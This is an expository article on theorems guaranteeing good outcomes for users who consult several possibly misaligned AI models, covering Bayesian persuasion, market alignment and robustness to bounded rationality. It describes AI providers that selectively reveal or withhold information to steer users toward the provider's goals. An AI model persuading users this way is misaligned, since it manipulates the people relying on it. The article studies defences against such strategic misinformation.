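# Guarantees for AI protocols that do not assume perfectly rational users or models

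## A user, several AI models and what the guarantee assumes

A protocol for consulting AI models is a set of rules for who sends messages to whom, in what order, and how the user then reaches a decision. Computer scientists and economists have begun to prove theorems, called guarantees, that the user of such a protocol will do well, sometimes nearly as well as if she had consulted a model that shared her aims exactly. The guarantees of most interest for AI safety cover misaligned models, whose aims differ from the user's. For example, a model might favor its sponsor's products, or its training might have gone slightly wrong.

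Many of these theorems assume that the user asks the models the best possible questions, draws exactly the right conclusions from the answers and then picks the best available action. They also assume that the companies behind the models choose their strategies perfectly. Nobody behaves this way, and it is an open problem whether the guarantees still hold without these assumptions. Stating the problem exactly requires some terms from probability and game theory, which are easiest to learn from a case with one adviser and one yes-or-no decision.

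### One adviser and one decision

Bayesian persuasion is the theory of how someone who controls information can influence someone who acts on it, even when the second person knows what the first is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) adapted the example to drug approval in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*.

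A drug company wants a regulator to approve a new drug. The drug is either good or bad, and this unknown fact is the *state* of the world. Before any testing, both sides believe the drug is good with probability 1/3, and this belief is their *prior*. *Utility* is a number measuring how much a party likes an outcome. The regulator gets 1 for a correct decision (approving a good drug or rejecting a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one. The company gets 1 for an approval, whether the drug is good or bad.

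The company can influence her only through the design of a clinical trial. Mathematically, a trial is a *signal*, a list of how likely each result is in each state. *Commitment* here means that the company fixes the design in advance and has to report whatever result comes out. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that real companies must submit the designs of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration ahead of time. Without commitment, the company would report a pass every time, and the regulator, knowing this, would learn nothing from a pass.

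Once the result is in, the regulator updates her prior by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior belief*:

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / [P(pass | good) × P(good) + P(pass | bad) × P(bad)]

She then plays a *best response*, the action with the highest expected utility. Here, she approves when the posterior is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and the theory allows her to side with the company.

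With a worthless trial her belief stays at 1/3, so she rejects everything. The company gets no approvals and she is right two thirds of the time. A perfect trial makes her right every time and wins approval for the one third of drugs that are good. The company can do better than either by designing a trial that passes every good drug and also half of the bad ones:

P(pass) = 1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3

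P(good | pass) = (1 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

P(good | fail) = 0

The regulator approves every drug that passes, so two thirds of drugs win approval even though everyone, including her, knows that only one third are good. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Her posterior probability that a drug is good is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to the prior of 1/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging requirement is the only limit Bayesian rationality puts on the beliefs a sender can bring about.

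The company cannot gain by passing bad drugs more often. If the trial passes them with probability x, her posterior that a drug is good after a pass is 1/(1 + 2x). This drops below 1/2 as soon as x exceeds 1/2, and then she rejects everything. So the company's best trial leaves her exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting a drug that passes.

The trial does not make the regulator more accurate on average. She is right half the time after a pass and always after a fail, so her overall accuracy is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, the same as with no trial. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a larger version with an AI model as the sender. The state is a string of yes-or-no facts, the user wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the model's objective is to make her guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent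 of one another and the model persuades optimally, she does no better than she would by relying on her prior alone. Correlations between the facts can help her, but her payoff never exceeds 3/2 of what the prior alone would give (the best example they construct reaches about 1.26).

This deal is poor, but the regulator's rationality keeps it from getting worse. If she ignored the trial's design and believed every pass, the company's best trial would be one that passes every drug. She would then approve every drug and be right one third of the time, half as often as if she had disregarded the trial entirely.

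Suppose there is a second sender, a rival firm that gets a payoff of 1 from every rejection and can commission its own trial of the same drug. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. The company's half-honest trial, with the rival doing nothing, is not an equilibrium, because the rival gets rejections one third of the time and could raise that to two thirds by running a perfect trial. If both firms run perfect trials, neither can change any decision by altering its own trial, because the regulator still learns the truth from the other. This is an equilibrium, and in it the regulator is always right, even though neither firm cares about the truth.

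### Several AI models and the order of moves

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend this idea to a user and several AI providers who hold long conversations instead of sending one message. (The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the revision of February 2026 is the one followed here. The user's name in it is Alice, and every provider is Bob.)

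Their motivating case is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug makers. Each model wants the patient treated well, other things equal, but also leans toward its sponsor's drug. Since every drug has one maker, the biases cancel when all the makers take part, and the plain average of the models' utilities is the doctor's own. The general condition is *market alignment*. There must be non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y

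| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

where u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is provider i's, and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. No single provider has to be anywhere near the user, as long as some weighted average is. In the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the abstract reports simulations in which competition reliably helped the user when this condition held, and did not always help when it failed.

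The game then runs in this order:

1. All providers commit at the same time, each to a *conversation rule*. The rule gives the probability of every possible next message, given the model's information and its conversation so far. Deploying a model with fixed weights is the real-world version of this step.
2. The user sees all these rules. She picks a conversation rule of her own, which can use everything that any of the models has told her, and a decision rule that turns finished conversations into an action.
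3. Chance draws the state and both sides' private information from the prior. The user sees her part (the patient in front of her, for instance) and the models see theirs. Nobody sees the state.
4. The user and the models talk for a fixed number of rounds. Each conversation is private, so no model reads what another has written.
5. She acts, and everyone receives the utility that her action yields in the true state.

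Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which leaders move first, knowing how the follower will respond. A provider's utility depends on what the user does and on the state. A drug maker therefore benefits just as much if a competitor's model persuades the user to prescribe the drug maker's product, which is unusual for a company.

Collina and colleagues compare the user's utility with an *aligned benchmark*, the utility she would get from a single model that shared her aims exactly. Under market alignment and a further condition on what such a model could teach her, her utility comes within 2ε of the benchmark in every Nash equilibrium. The further condition is unnecessary in a variant of the game where she first evaluates the models and then uses only the best one.

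In move 2, the theorem assumes that the user sees each model's full conversation rule, a table of what the model would send in every situation. In practice, as Collina and colleagues explain, she sees a rule only indirectly, by knowing which model she has opened and having some experience, her own and other people's, of its earlier answers.

### Five idealizations

The argument rests on five assumptions about how the participants behave and what they know.

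1. **The user uses the models optimally.** Out of all possible conversation rules she picks one that maximizes her expected utility against the rules the providers have deployed. She might put the same question to every model, follow up only with the most promising one, or show one model's answer to the others and ask for critiques. The theorem supposes that she finds the best of all such strategies.
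2. **She forms correct posteriors.** When the conversations end, she knows the exact expected utility of each action given her own information and everything the models wrote. The drug regulator needed two numbers for this, the chance of a pass for a good drug and for a bad one. The user of several chatbots needs to know how likely the entire set of transcripts was in each possible state.
3. **She acts optimally on them.** She takes the action with the highest expected utility and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Even the tie-breaking can matter, since the drug company's two thirds depends on a regulator who approves when she is exactly indifferent.
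4. **Everyone shares a correct prior.** The user and the providers all know the true joint distribution of the state, her information and theirs.
5. **The providers are in equilibrium.** Each provider's rule is a best response to the other providers' rules, given how the user will react.

Camara and colleagues criticize the fourth idealization on two grounds. A real designer is unlikely to know the distribution, and even one who did could not assume that the participants knew it too. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many users, loosens the requirement slightly. For each provider, a user needs to know only the joint distribution of her own information, the state and that provider's information. She does not need to know how different providers' information is related. The paper keeps the first three idealizations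 in full, since each user still chooses her provider, questions and action optimally.

The fifth concerns the AI side, where the theory again assumes more than anyone has established. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reviews how language models play games and finds no general guarantee that independently deployed agents will settle into predictable equilibrium behavior. The paper then proves such a result for repeated games, but the proof requires agents that update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule and learn to best-respond. It therefore idealizes how the agents reason instead of assuming the equilibrium outcome.

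The five assumptions can fail separately. Someone may update correctly from a wrong prior, or hold the right posterior and then choose carelessly. But the assumptions also depend on one another. The value of a question depends on how the user will use the answer, so the first assumption presupposes the second and third. The fifth presupposes all three, because a provider picks its rule by predicting the user's response. An estimate of the harm from human error can therefore be too low if it holds the models fixed and counts only the user's mistakes. The credulous regulator misread the trial she had, and her credulity also gave the company a reason to run a worse one.

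Other work makes similar assumptions. Kamenica (2019), a survey of Bayesian persuasion, describes the field as the study of decision makers who understand how information arises and react to it "in a rational (Bayesian) manner". Commitment is a further assumption, but it concerns the technology more than anyone's reasoning. Collina and colleagues defend it for today's models with fixed weights, but expect it to fit less well as AI agents carry more memory between sessions.

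In their discussion, they call the analysis highly stylized, single out the assumption that the user forms correct posteriors, and note that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler games. They see protocols whose guarantees do not rest on "computationally implausible behavior on the part of the participants" as a key direction for research. In one of their own results, the user reports her honest expectations and then chooses by *quantal response*, picking better actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best. This loosens the first and third idealizations but not the second, because the expectations she reports must still be exactly right.

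The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped to fund the paper, raises the same worry in its research agenda. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the problem of how sensitive Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is to bounded rationality (reasoning with limited time, memory or skill) and to errors when a misaligned AI is the sender. It also includes a problem about debate, a protocol in which AI models argue against each other before a judge. Much work on debate represents bounded rationality as a limit on computing power, and the institute asks whether formalizing it differently would lead to different equilibria.

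### Whose payoff and whose rationality

Whose payoff a theorem of this kind protects is a separate question from whose rationality it assumes. Collina and colleagues protect the user's payoff and assume that both she and the providers play perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best achievable payoff, assuming a rational receiver. Yachbes and Tardos also assume a rational receiver but study her payoff, and their main bound is an upper limit on it, which does not guarantee her a minimum.

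Camara and colleagues drop the common prior and let the drugs arrive in any sequence. Instead of Bayesian updating, they assume that the regulator has a form of low regret, which is a far weaker assumption than perfect rationality. It means that, looking back over many drugs, she could not have done much better by consistently changing how she responded. The company uses their mechanisms to choose trials and, under suitable conditions, does nearly as well as it would have with the best single trial in hindsight. A user worried about misaligned advisers is in the regulator's position, so this guarantee does not protect the user's payoff.

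If the trial in the original example stays the same but the regulator starts from a prior of 0.32 when the truth is 1/3, her posterior after a pass is 0.32/0.66, or about 0.48, so she rejects every drug. The company's approvals fall from two thirds to zero, while she is still right two thirds of the time, as before. A theorem that made the protocol tolerate this error would help the company a great deal and would not help her. For the regulator who believes every pass, tolerating the error would help her and not the company, because her mistake raises the company's approvals to 100 percent and halves her own payoff.

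## The case for assuming a perfectly rational user

A user of AI models can do badly because she misreads their output, or because their output may omit information she needs when the providers gain from withholding it. The argument for the five idealizations is that they rule out the first problem; nobody defends them as a description of people. When a theorem's user makes no mistakes, any remaining loss comes from the providers' incentives or from limits on what the models know and can express, and training her in statistics would not recover it. A favorable theorem shows how much incentives alone can help her.

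Economists have long used the assumption this way. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who supply verifiable information to a decision maker they hope to influence. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and about what each party wants, she may not need the parties to compete. She can, for instance, treat silence as bad news. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Assuming a sophisticated decision maker makes it possible to separate the effect of competition from the effect of her sophistication. But a theorem about competition may get much of its strength from the sophistication it assumes.

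Assuming perfect rationality also gives exact bounds, against which later work can measure losses. The main theorem of Collina and colleagues shows that a perfectly rational user comes within 2ε of the aligned benchmark. When they instead let her choose by quantal response, the loss from her imperfect choices appears as a separate term.

### Market alignment with numbers

The theorem assumes market alignment, the condition that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant c, is always within ε of the user's utility. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs, A and B, for the same illness, and which drug is better depends on the patient. The doctor's utility is 0.5 if she prescribes the better drug and 0.2 if she prescribes the worse one. Each drug's maker runs a medical model. Each maker's utility equals the doctor's, plus 0.5 whenever she prescribes its drug.

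| Better drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| B | A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Each maker prefers its own drug even for patients who would do better on the other one (a utility of 0.7 versus 0.5). Yet the average of the two makers' utilities equals the doctor's utility plus 0.25 in every row, so market alignment holds with equal weights, c = −0.25 and ε = 0. Nobody has to know the weights, because the theorem requires only that they exist.

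Adding a third drug, C, whose maker has no model, is enough to break the cancellation. The average of the two makers' utilities now exceeds the doctor's utility by 0.25 when she prescribes A or B, and equals it when she prescribes C. The best constant is halfway between these differences, which leaves ε = 0.125. A guarantee of "within 2ε" then permits a loss of 0.25, nearly as large as the 0.3 gap between always choosing the best drug and always choosing a bad one.

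Collina and colleagues offer a second route to market alignment, for providers who try to build an aligned model and miss. If each model's utility is random, is right on average and is independent of the others, then the plain average of many models lands close to the user's utility. They show that k models are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

k > [ln(2 × number of actions × number of states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

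For 10 actions, 100 states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 530 models. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer might also work. The independence assumption is harder to accept, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods. The models probably share some errors as a result, and no choice of weights can remove an error that all of them share.

### The theorem and its proof

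Let C* denote the most helpful conversation rule, the one a perfectly aligned provider would deploy. The aligned benchmark, U*, is the utility the user gets from C*. In this model all providers have the same information, so any of them could deploy C*.

The theorem also requires that when one provider switches to C* and the others keep their rules, the joint distribution of the user's action and the state is the same whichever provider switched. This must be true for any set of deployed rules. The condition is met if C* lets the user learn the best action given everything that she and the models know, for example because the messages are long enough to pass on all of the models' information. What the other models write then makes no difference. If C* conveys only part of the information, she may fill the gaps from the other models, and which models those are depends on who switched.

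**Theorem 1.** If market alignment holds with error ε and the outcome does not depend on which provider switches to C*, then the user's expected utility in every Nash equilibrium is at least U* − 2ε.

The proof has six steps. E_N means an average over outcomes in the equilibrium, and E_S means an average over outcomes after a switch to C*.

1. Take any Nash equilibrium and let provider i switch to C*. The user could ignore all the other models and use this one as she would use a perfectly aligned model, which would give her U*. She picks the best way of using what is on offer, so E_S[u] ≥ U*. *This step uses the user's rationality.* She has to notice the switch, work out how to exploit the new rule, interpret the answers correctly and act on them.
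2. By the extra condition, the outcome after the switch is the same for every i. *This step uses her rationality too*, because her action must depend on what she has learned and never on who told her. A doctor who believes a statement from one brand's model and doubts the identical statement from another's would break it.
3. No provider gains by switching, since this is an equilibrium. So E_S[Uᵢ] ≤ E_N[Uᵢ] for every i. *This is the providers' rationality, but it relies on hers*, because each provider compares the two outcomes by predicting how a perfect user would respond.
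4. Multiply each of these inequalities by the weight wᵢ and add them up. This gives E_S[w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ] ≤ E_N[w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ].
5. Market alignment lets the user's utility stand in for the weighted sums, at a cost of ε on each side. The left side is at least U* − c − ε, and the right side is at most E_N[u] − c + ε.
6. The constant c cancels, which leaves E_N[u] ≥ U* − 2ε.

Steps 4 to 6 are arithmetic and hold for any user at all. Her rationality enters in the first three.

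In the drug-maker example, suppose each drug is better for half of the patients, neither maker's model reveals anything, and the doctor prescribes A by default. She gets 0.35 on average, maker A gets 0.85 and maker B gets 0.35. If maker B then deploys a model that always names the better drug, the doctor gets 0.5 and each maker gets 0.75. Maker B gains 0.40, so it was not an equilibrium for both models to reveal nothing. Maker A loses 0.10, but the makers' combined payoff rises from 1.20 to 1.50. It had to rise because, under market alignment, the weighted sum of the makers' payoffs moves with the doctor's. So whenever she is doing worse than she could, at least one maker would profit from helping her.

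If the doctor never notices that model B has become truthful and keeps prescribing A, maker B gains nothing from its honesty, and maker A already has its best possible outcome. Silence on both sides is therefore an equilibrium. It gives the doctor 0.35, whereas the theorem guarantees a perfectly rational user 0.5. The makers' aims are the same as before, but her inattention has removed the reward for helping her.

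The providers' strategic reasoning also matters. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who consults a prosecutor and a defense attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' utilities add up to hers. Suppose each lawyer tries to persuade her as if the other weren't there. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict on the prior anyway. The defense attorney labels all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, and the judge, who breaks ties in favor of acquittal, acquits them all. Her expected utility is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer, while a fully informed judge would get 2. The lawyers' offsetting biases therefore help her here only if the lawyers respond to each other.

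### One misaligned model, and models that know different things

With only one provider, the user has no rival to reward for honesty. Yachbes and Tardos use a bit-guessing model to measure how much she can still gain when the provider wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. They prove that, when the provider persuades optimally, she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 of the n facts right, where R₀ is the number she would expect to get right from the prior alone. The AI model therefore closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. The 3/2 limit follows because the prior alone always gets her at least n/2.

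In the proof, the user scores one point for each fact she guesses correctly, and the provider scores one point for each fact on which she guesses "yes". Their combined score on a fact is at most 2 if the fact is true and 1 if it is false. Summing over all the facts limits their combined payoff, so a large payoff for the provider forces the user's down. The provider can always secure a fairly large payoff by drawing a second list of facts at random from the prior and showing the user both this list and the true one, without revealing which is which. She finds the two equally likely to be the true list, so for any fact that is true on either list, guessing "yes" is at least as good for her as guessing "no". The optimal scheme must give the provider at least as large a payoff as this one does, and the bound follows.

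The paper's best example has six correlated facts. Using only her prior, the user guesses 3.1 of them correctly on average. With the provider's optimal scheme, she guesses 3.9 correctly, a ratio of 39/31. The maximum possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2. The gain is close to zero when the facts are nearly independent. If every possible list of n facts is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most ηn correct guesses.

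The idealization makes this kind of result possible. The user in the six-fact example reasons perfectly, and the model knows all six answers and could send them, so the 2.1 facts she still gets wrong result entirely from the provider's incentives. Under Theorem 1, with ε = 0 and models able to pass on everything they know, she would get all six right.

A perfect best response is not always the user's best policy, though, which complicates its use as a benchmark. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. A buyer gains from a good product, loses as much from a bad one, and can buy from one seller or from neither. Suppose there are two sellers, each product is good with probability 1/3, independently of the other, and seller B is honest. If seller A is also honest, it makes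 a sale at most 1/3 of the time. If A instead uses a test that passes every good product and half of the bad ones, a pass leaves the buyer indifferent between buying and not buying. She then buys from A whenever its product passes and B's is bad, which happens 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the time, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

Teja and colleagues work out which priors make honesty an equilibrium when the buyer always takes the best action. They then let her commit in advance to a different policy for acting on her beliefs, and prove that for any prior she can find a policy that makes full honesty an equilibrium and gives her the highest possible payoff. In the example, she could refuse any product she is not certain about, so Seller A would have no reason to pass bad products. But she must be willing to turn down a product that is probably good, which a best-responding buyer would never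 do. She also still needs exact posteriors to carry out the policy, so this weakens the assumption about her choices but not the one about her beliefs.

These sellers meet neither condition of market alignment's main theorem. They care about sales regardless of quality, so no weighted average of their utilities tracks the buyer's, and no seller could replace another in informing her.

### Many users with different aims

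A provider with millions of customers cannot fit its model to a single utility function. In their follow-up paper, Collina and colleagues let each provider's utility depend on the actions of many users, each of whom picks one provider to consult. They compare personalized models, where a provider can deploy a different conversation rule for each user, with anonymous models, where everyone gets the same rule. Account-based chatbots with memory are personalized, while models with openly downloadable weights are anonymous.

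Their condition, *Weak Market Alignment*, has two parts. Each provider's utility must split, up to an error ε_P, into a weighted sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. And each user's utility must be, up to an error ε_U, a non-negative combination of the terms that concern her. With personalized models, user i then gets at least

benchmark − 2ε_U − 2ε_P μᵢ

in every Nash equilibrium. The factor μᵢ is large when the providers whose aims make up her utility put little weight on her. The benchmark is lower than before, because it counts only information that all the relevant providers share. In return, only some of the providers in the market have to satisfy the condition, and a newcomer with arbitrary preferences does not weaken the guarantee for existing users.

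The proof applies the argument for Theorem 1 to one user at a time. If a user is doing badly, some provider could profit by offering her a better rule without changing anything for anyone else.

An anonymous model removes that option. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which two users want to identify one of M equally likely states and two providers know the answer. Put M = 11, and let each user get 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. With no information, a guess is worth only 1/11, so both users abstain and each provider gets 2/3. If a provider reveals the answer, both users read it, and the provider gives up 2/3 to gain 1/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium in which each user gets 0.1 when she could have had 1.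 With personalized models, provider 1 would inform user 1 alone, provider 2 would inform user 2 alone, and each user would get 1. (Each provider would end up with only 1/3, so the users gain at the providers' expense.)

The guarantee holds again for anonymous models under a stricter condition. Each relevant provider's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities, and one rule, such as full disclosure, must be best for every user. Even then, adding a user can break the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user everything, but tells that user nothing once a second user arrives, and the first user's utility drops from 1 to 2/3.

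The assumption that every user chooses optimally matters more here than with a single user. A provider that can tailor its model to a person's aims can presumably also tailor it to her mistakes, and a theorem that assumes users make no mistakes leaves out this danger. The finding that personalization helps may therefore not hold for real people.

### What the experiments test

Collina and colleagues tested market alignment on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios, the "user" was a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) prompted to judge like an everyday person, and it scored 1,000 scenarios from 0 to 100. They then had a larger model rephrase the prompt 100 times and treated each version as an imperfect attempt to copy the user's values. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the user's utility was the average rating real people gave each film, and the 100 imperfect copies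 were again variations on a prompt.

In both cases they looked for the weighted combination of copies that came closest to the user and tested it on held-out data. With all 100 copies and weights adding up to 1, the combination's mean squared error was about 52 percent lower than the best single copy's on ETHICS and about 71 percent lower on MovieLens. Without that constraint on the weights, the reductions were about 52 and 75 percent. The plain average of the copies did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single copy. Results were similar when the copies came from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS or fans of six film genres for MovieLens.

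The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers from people and nine language models to Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Collina and colleagues picked 50 random respondents from each of four surveys and tried to match each person's answers with a combination of the models' answers. The best non-negative combination consistently fit better than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the fit.

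The follow-up paper replaces individual respondents with demographic groups and finds the same pattern, though the groups that were hardest to match had errors 5 to 20 percent above the average for their category. Under the stricter condition for anonymous models, the fitting error was about 30 to 40 percent larger. The theorem multiplies twice that error by a factor that depends on how much the most attentive provider cares about each user. For groups divided by political ideology, the factor for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and above 10,000 with the worst. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, even a factor of 7 makes the guarantee meaningless unless the error is below about 0.07. Adding one or two more models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

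These are averages, but the theorems need a bound on the worst case over every action and state. A small average error is necessary for such a bound but not sufficient. The models in these tests also supplied opinions rather than competing on anyone's behalf, and the researchers treated those opinions as if they were the aims of strategic providers.

Other simulations in the original paper did include competition, in the variant where the user picks one model after a trial period. They used small tables of utilities for a user and up to five or six providers. Two tables were synthetic, and one used MovieLens ratings, with fans of six genres as the providers. Each provider began with the rule that was best for itself, and the user selected the provider whose rule was best for her. The others then took turns proposing rules that would benefit both themselves and her, until none could find one.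 The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and usually exceeded it. In some cases it equaled the bound at a nonzero ε, so the 2ε cannot be improved in general. In about a quarter of the MovieLens markets, the back-and-forth led to an equilibrium that was better for her than the worst one, and in most cases adding just a second provider helped her significantly.

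The experiments provide evidence that market alignment can hold approximately, and that equilibria match the theorem's predictions when the user is perfectly rational. They don't test whether users are rational, because the fitting experiments have no user who makes decisions and the simulated user computes her exact expected utility from every rule she is offered.

Some evidence from human subjects supports the underlying persuasion theory. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021, *Competition in Persuasion*) compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The single senders used noisy signals and the receivers followed their suggestions, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Two senders revealed more in total than one. However, the receivers had far less to interpret than someone comparing long conversations with several chatbots.

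## Allowing for small errors in beliefs and choices

Most people who take advice make only small errors, such as misjudging a probability by a few points or picking an option almost as good as the best. If the consequences of small errors were small, a theorem about perfect users would be roughly true of real ones, and a designer would only have to check how quickly the guarantee weakens as the errors grow. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, borrow the idea of tolerating errors from computer engineering, where a fault-tolerant system keeps working when some of its parts fail.

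### A margin for error

The drug-approval example fails under small errors. The company's best trial leaves the regulator at a posterior of exactly 1/2 after a pass, so the slightest doubt turns every approval into a rejection. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives examples of such errors, with a seller of apples in place of the company. The buyer stops buying altogether if a good apple is worth 0.98 to her instead of 1, or if the seller's randomizing device labels 50.1 percent of the bad apples "probably good" instead of the intended 49.9 percent.

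The company can protect itself by passing 40 percent of the bad drugs instead of 50 percent:

P(pass) = 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.6

P(good | pass) = (1/3) / 0.6 ≈ 0.56

The safety margin lowers the approval rate from 2/3 to 0.6, but the regulator still approves if her posterior is 5 percentage points too low or if her prior is anywhere above 2/7 (about 0.29).

The margin also helps her, although the company added it only for its own benefit. The new trial catches more bad drugs, so she is right 73 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. But this depends on the direction of her errors. Suppose she is lenient and approves whenever doing so lowers her expected utility by at most 1/9. The company can then pass 62.5 percent of the bad drugs and win approval for 75 percent of all drugs. She is then right 58 percent of the time, less often than with no trial.

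A margin is not always available. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) describes a job applicant, qualified with probability 1/2, who chooses which referees a recruiter will hear from. The applicant gets 1 from a long contract, 0.1 from a short one and 0 from a rejection. If the recruiter values the two contracts equally for a qualified applicant and breaks ties in the applicant's favor, full disclosure gives the applicant 0.5 on average. If he values the long contract even slightly less, he never offers it, and no choice of referees gives the applicant more than 0.1. Better evidence cannot help, because no belief makes him strictly prefer the long contract.

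Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a sender's best payoff is sensitive to tiny changes in the receiver's preferences exactly when it depends on how the receiver breaks ties. They also show that this sensitivity does not occur for almost all combinations of utilities. The drug company's best trial is fragile, but its best payoff is not sensitive in this way, because trials with a thin margin do nearly as well.

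### Random mistakes in choosing

*Quantal response* is the standard model of a person who usually, but not always, picks the better option. If μₐ is her estimate of the expected utility of action a, she chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(λμₐ) / [sum of exp(λμ_b) over all actions b]

λ measures how rational she is. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she approaches a best response. At λ = 20, if one action is better than another by 0.1, she picks it about seven times as often.

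Collina and colleagues prove that choosing this way costs her at most ln|A|/λ, where |A| is the number of actions. With 4 actions and λ = 20, this is about 0.07. (The bound is generous: the largest loss that four actions can produce at this λ is about 0.03.)

Their theorem for several providers then says that, under market alignment with error ε, her expected utility in every equilibrium is at least

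aligned benchmark − 2ε − δ

The benchmark is what the same imperfect user would get from a single helpful provider, so it already includes the loss from her random choices. That loss appears as a separate term only when the benchmark is instead a user who knows everything and always picks the best action.

The new term δ replaces a strict condition in Theorem 1. There, the outcome had to be the same whichever provider switched to the helpful conversation rule. Here it may differ a little. Suppose that the helpful rule always brings the user's estimate of each action's utility within ε_u of the value she would compute if she had all the models' information. Her estimates after a switch by one provider and after a switch by another are then at most 2ε_u apart. Under quantal response, a difference of that size can multiply or divide each choice probability by at most exp(4λε_u). It follows that

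δ ≤ exp(4λε_u) − 1

The table gives both bounds for a user with 4 actions.

| λ | Cost of random choices | δ if ε_u = 0.001 | δ if ε_u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 54 |

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so a δ above 1 makes the guarantee useless. At λ = 20, this happens when the estimates are off by 0.01. With ε_u = 0.01, the sum of the two losses is at least about 0.5 for every value of λ.

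δ gets worse as the user becomes more rational, because a more rational user responds to tiny differences in her estimates, and those differences can depend on which provider informed her. A noisier user's choices change smoothly with her estimates. Collina and colleagues therefore offer a second reading of their model, in which a strategic user deliberately adopts quantal response to get a guarantee she could not otherwise have.

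The theorem also allows for less error in beliefs than the symbol ε_u suggests. The user must still report exact posterior expectations, so ε_u measures only what she has yet to learn from the conversation and does not cover mistakes in her reasoning.

Even this gap in her information is hard to close. Collina and colleagues bound it for long conversations, assuming information substitutes (roughly, each side's information is worth less once the other's is known). For 4 actions, their formula guarantees an ε_u of 0.001 with probability 99 percent only after more than 10²⁷ rounds. Far fewer may be enough, but the result shows only that the loss eventually vanishes and gives no useful figure for a conversation of ordinary length.

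### Any small mistake

Real mistakes may not follow the quantal formula. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) assumes much less about them. After each message, the receiver may choose any *approximate best response*, which is an action whose expected utility is within γ of the best one's. The receiver may even choose whichever of these actions is worst for the sender.

Unlike the quantal theorem, it allows for faulty beliefs. For example, if the receiver's posterior probability for every event is within 0.05 of the correct value, then the action that looks best to her is within 0.1 of the best action.

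Chen and Lin's main tool, *robustification*, generalizes the safety margin. It starts from a scheme in which each message recommends an action, as a pass recommends approval. The sender follows this scheme with probability 1 − α and otherwise recommends whatever is truly best for the receiver. Applying this to the company's optimal trial with α = 0.2 gives the 40 percent trial, in which good drugs pass as before and bad ones pass with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Mixing in honest recommendations changes the sender's payoff by at most α and gives the receiver a strict incentive to follow each recommendation, so small errors do not change the receiver's choice.

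The method works if every state has a single best action for the receiver and every action is the single best one in some state. Let μ_min be the probability of the least likely state, and Δ the smallest gap, in any state, between the best action and the next best. Chen and Lin prove two results, provided that γ/(μ_min Δ) is below 1:

- The sender has a scheme that secures its classic optimum minus γ/(μ_min Δ), whichever approximate best response the receiver uses.
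- No scheme gives the sender more than the classic optimum plus γ/(μ_min Δ), even if the receiver's errors all favor the sender.

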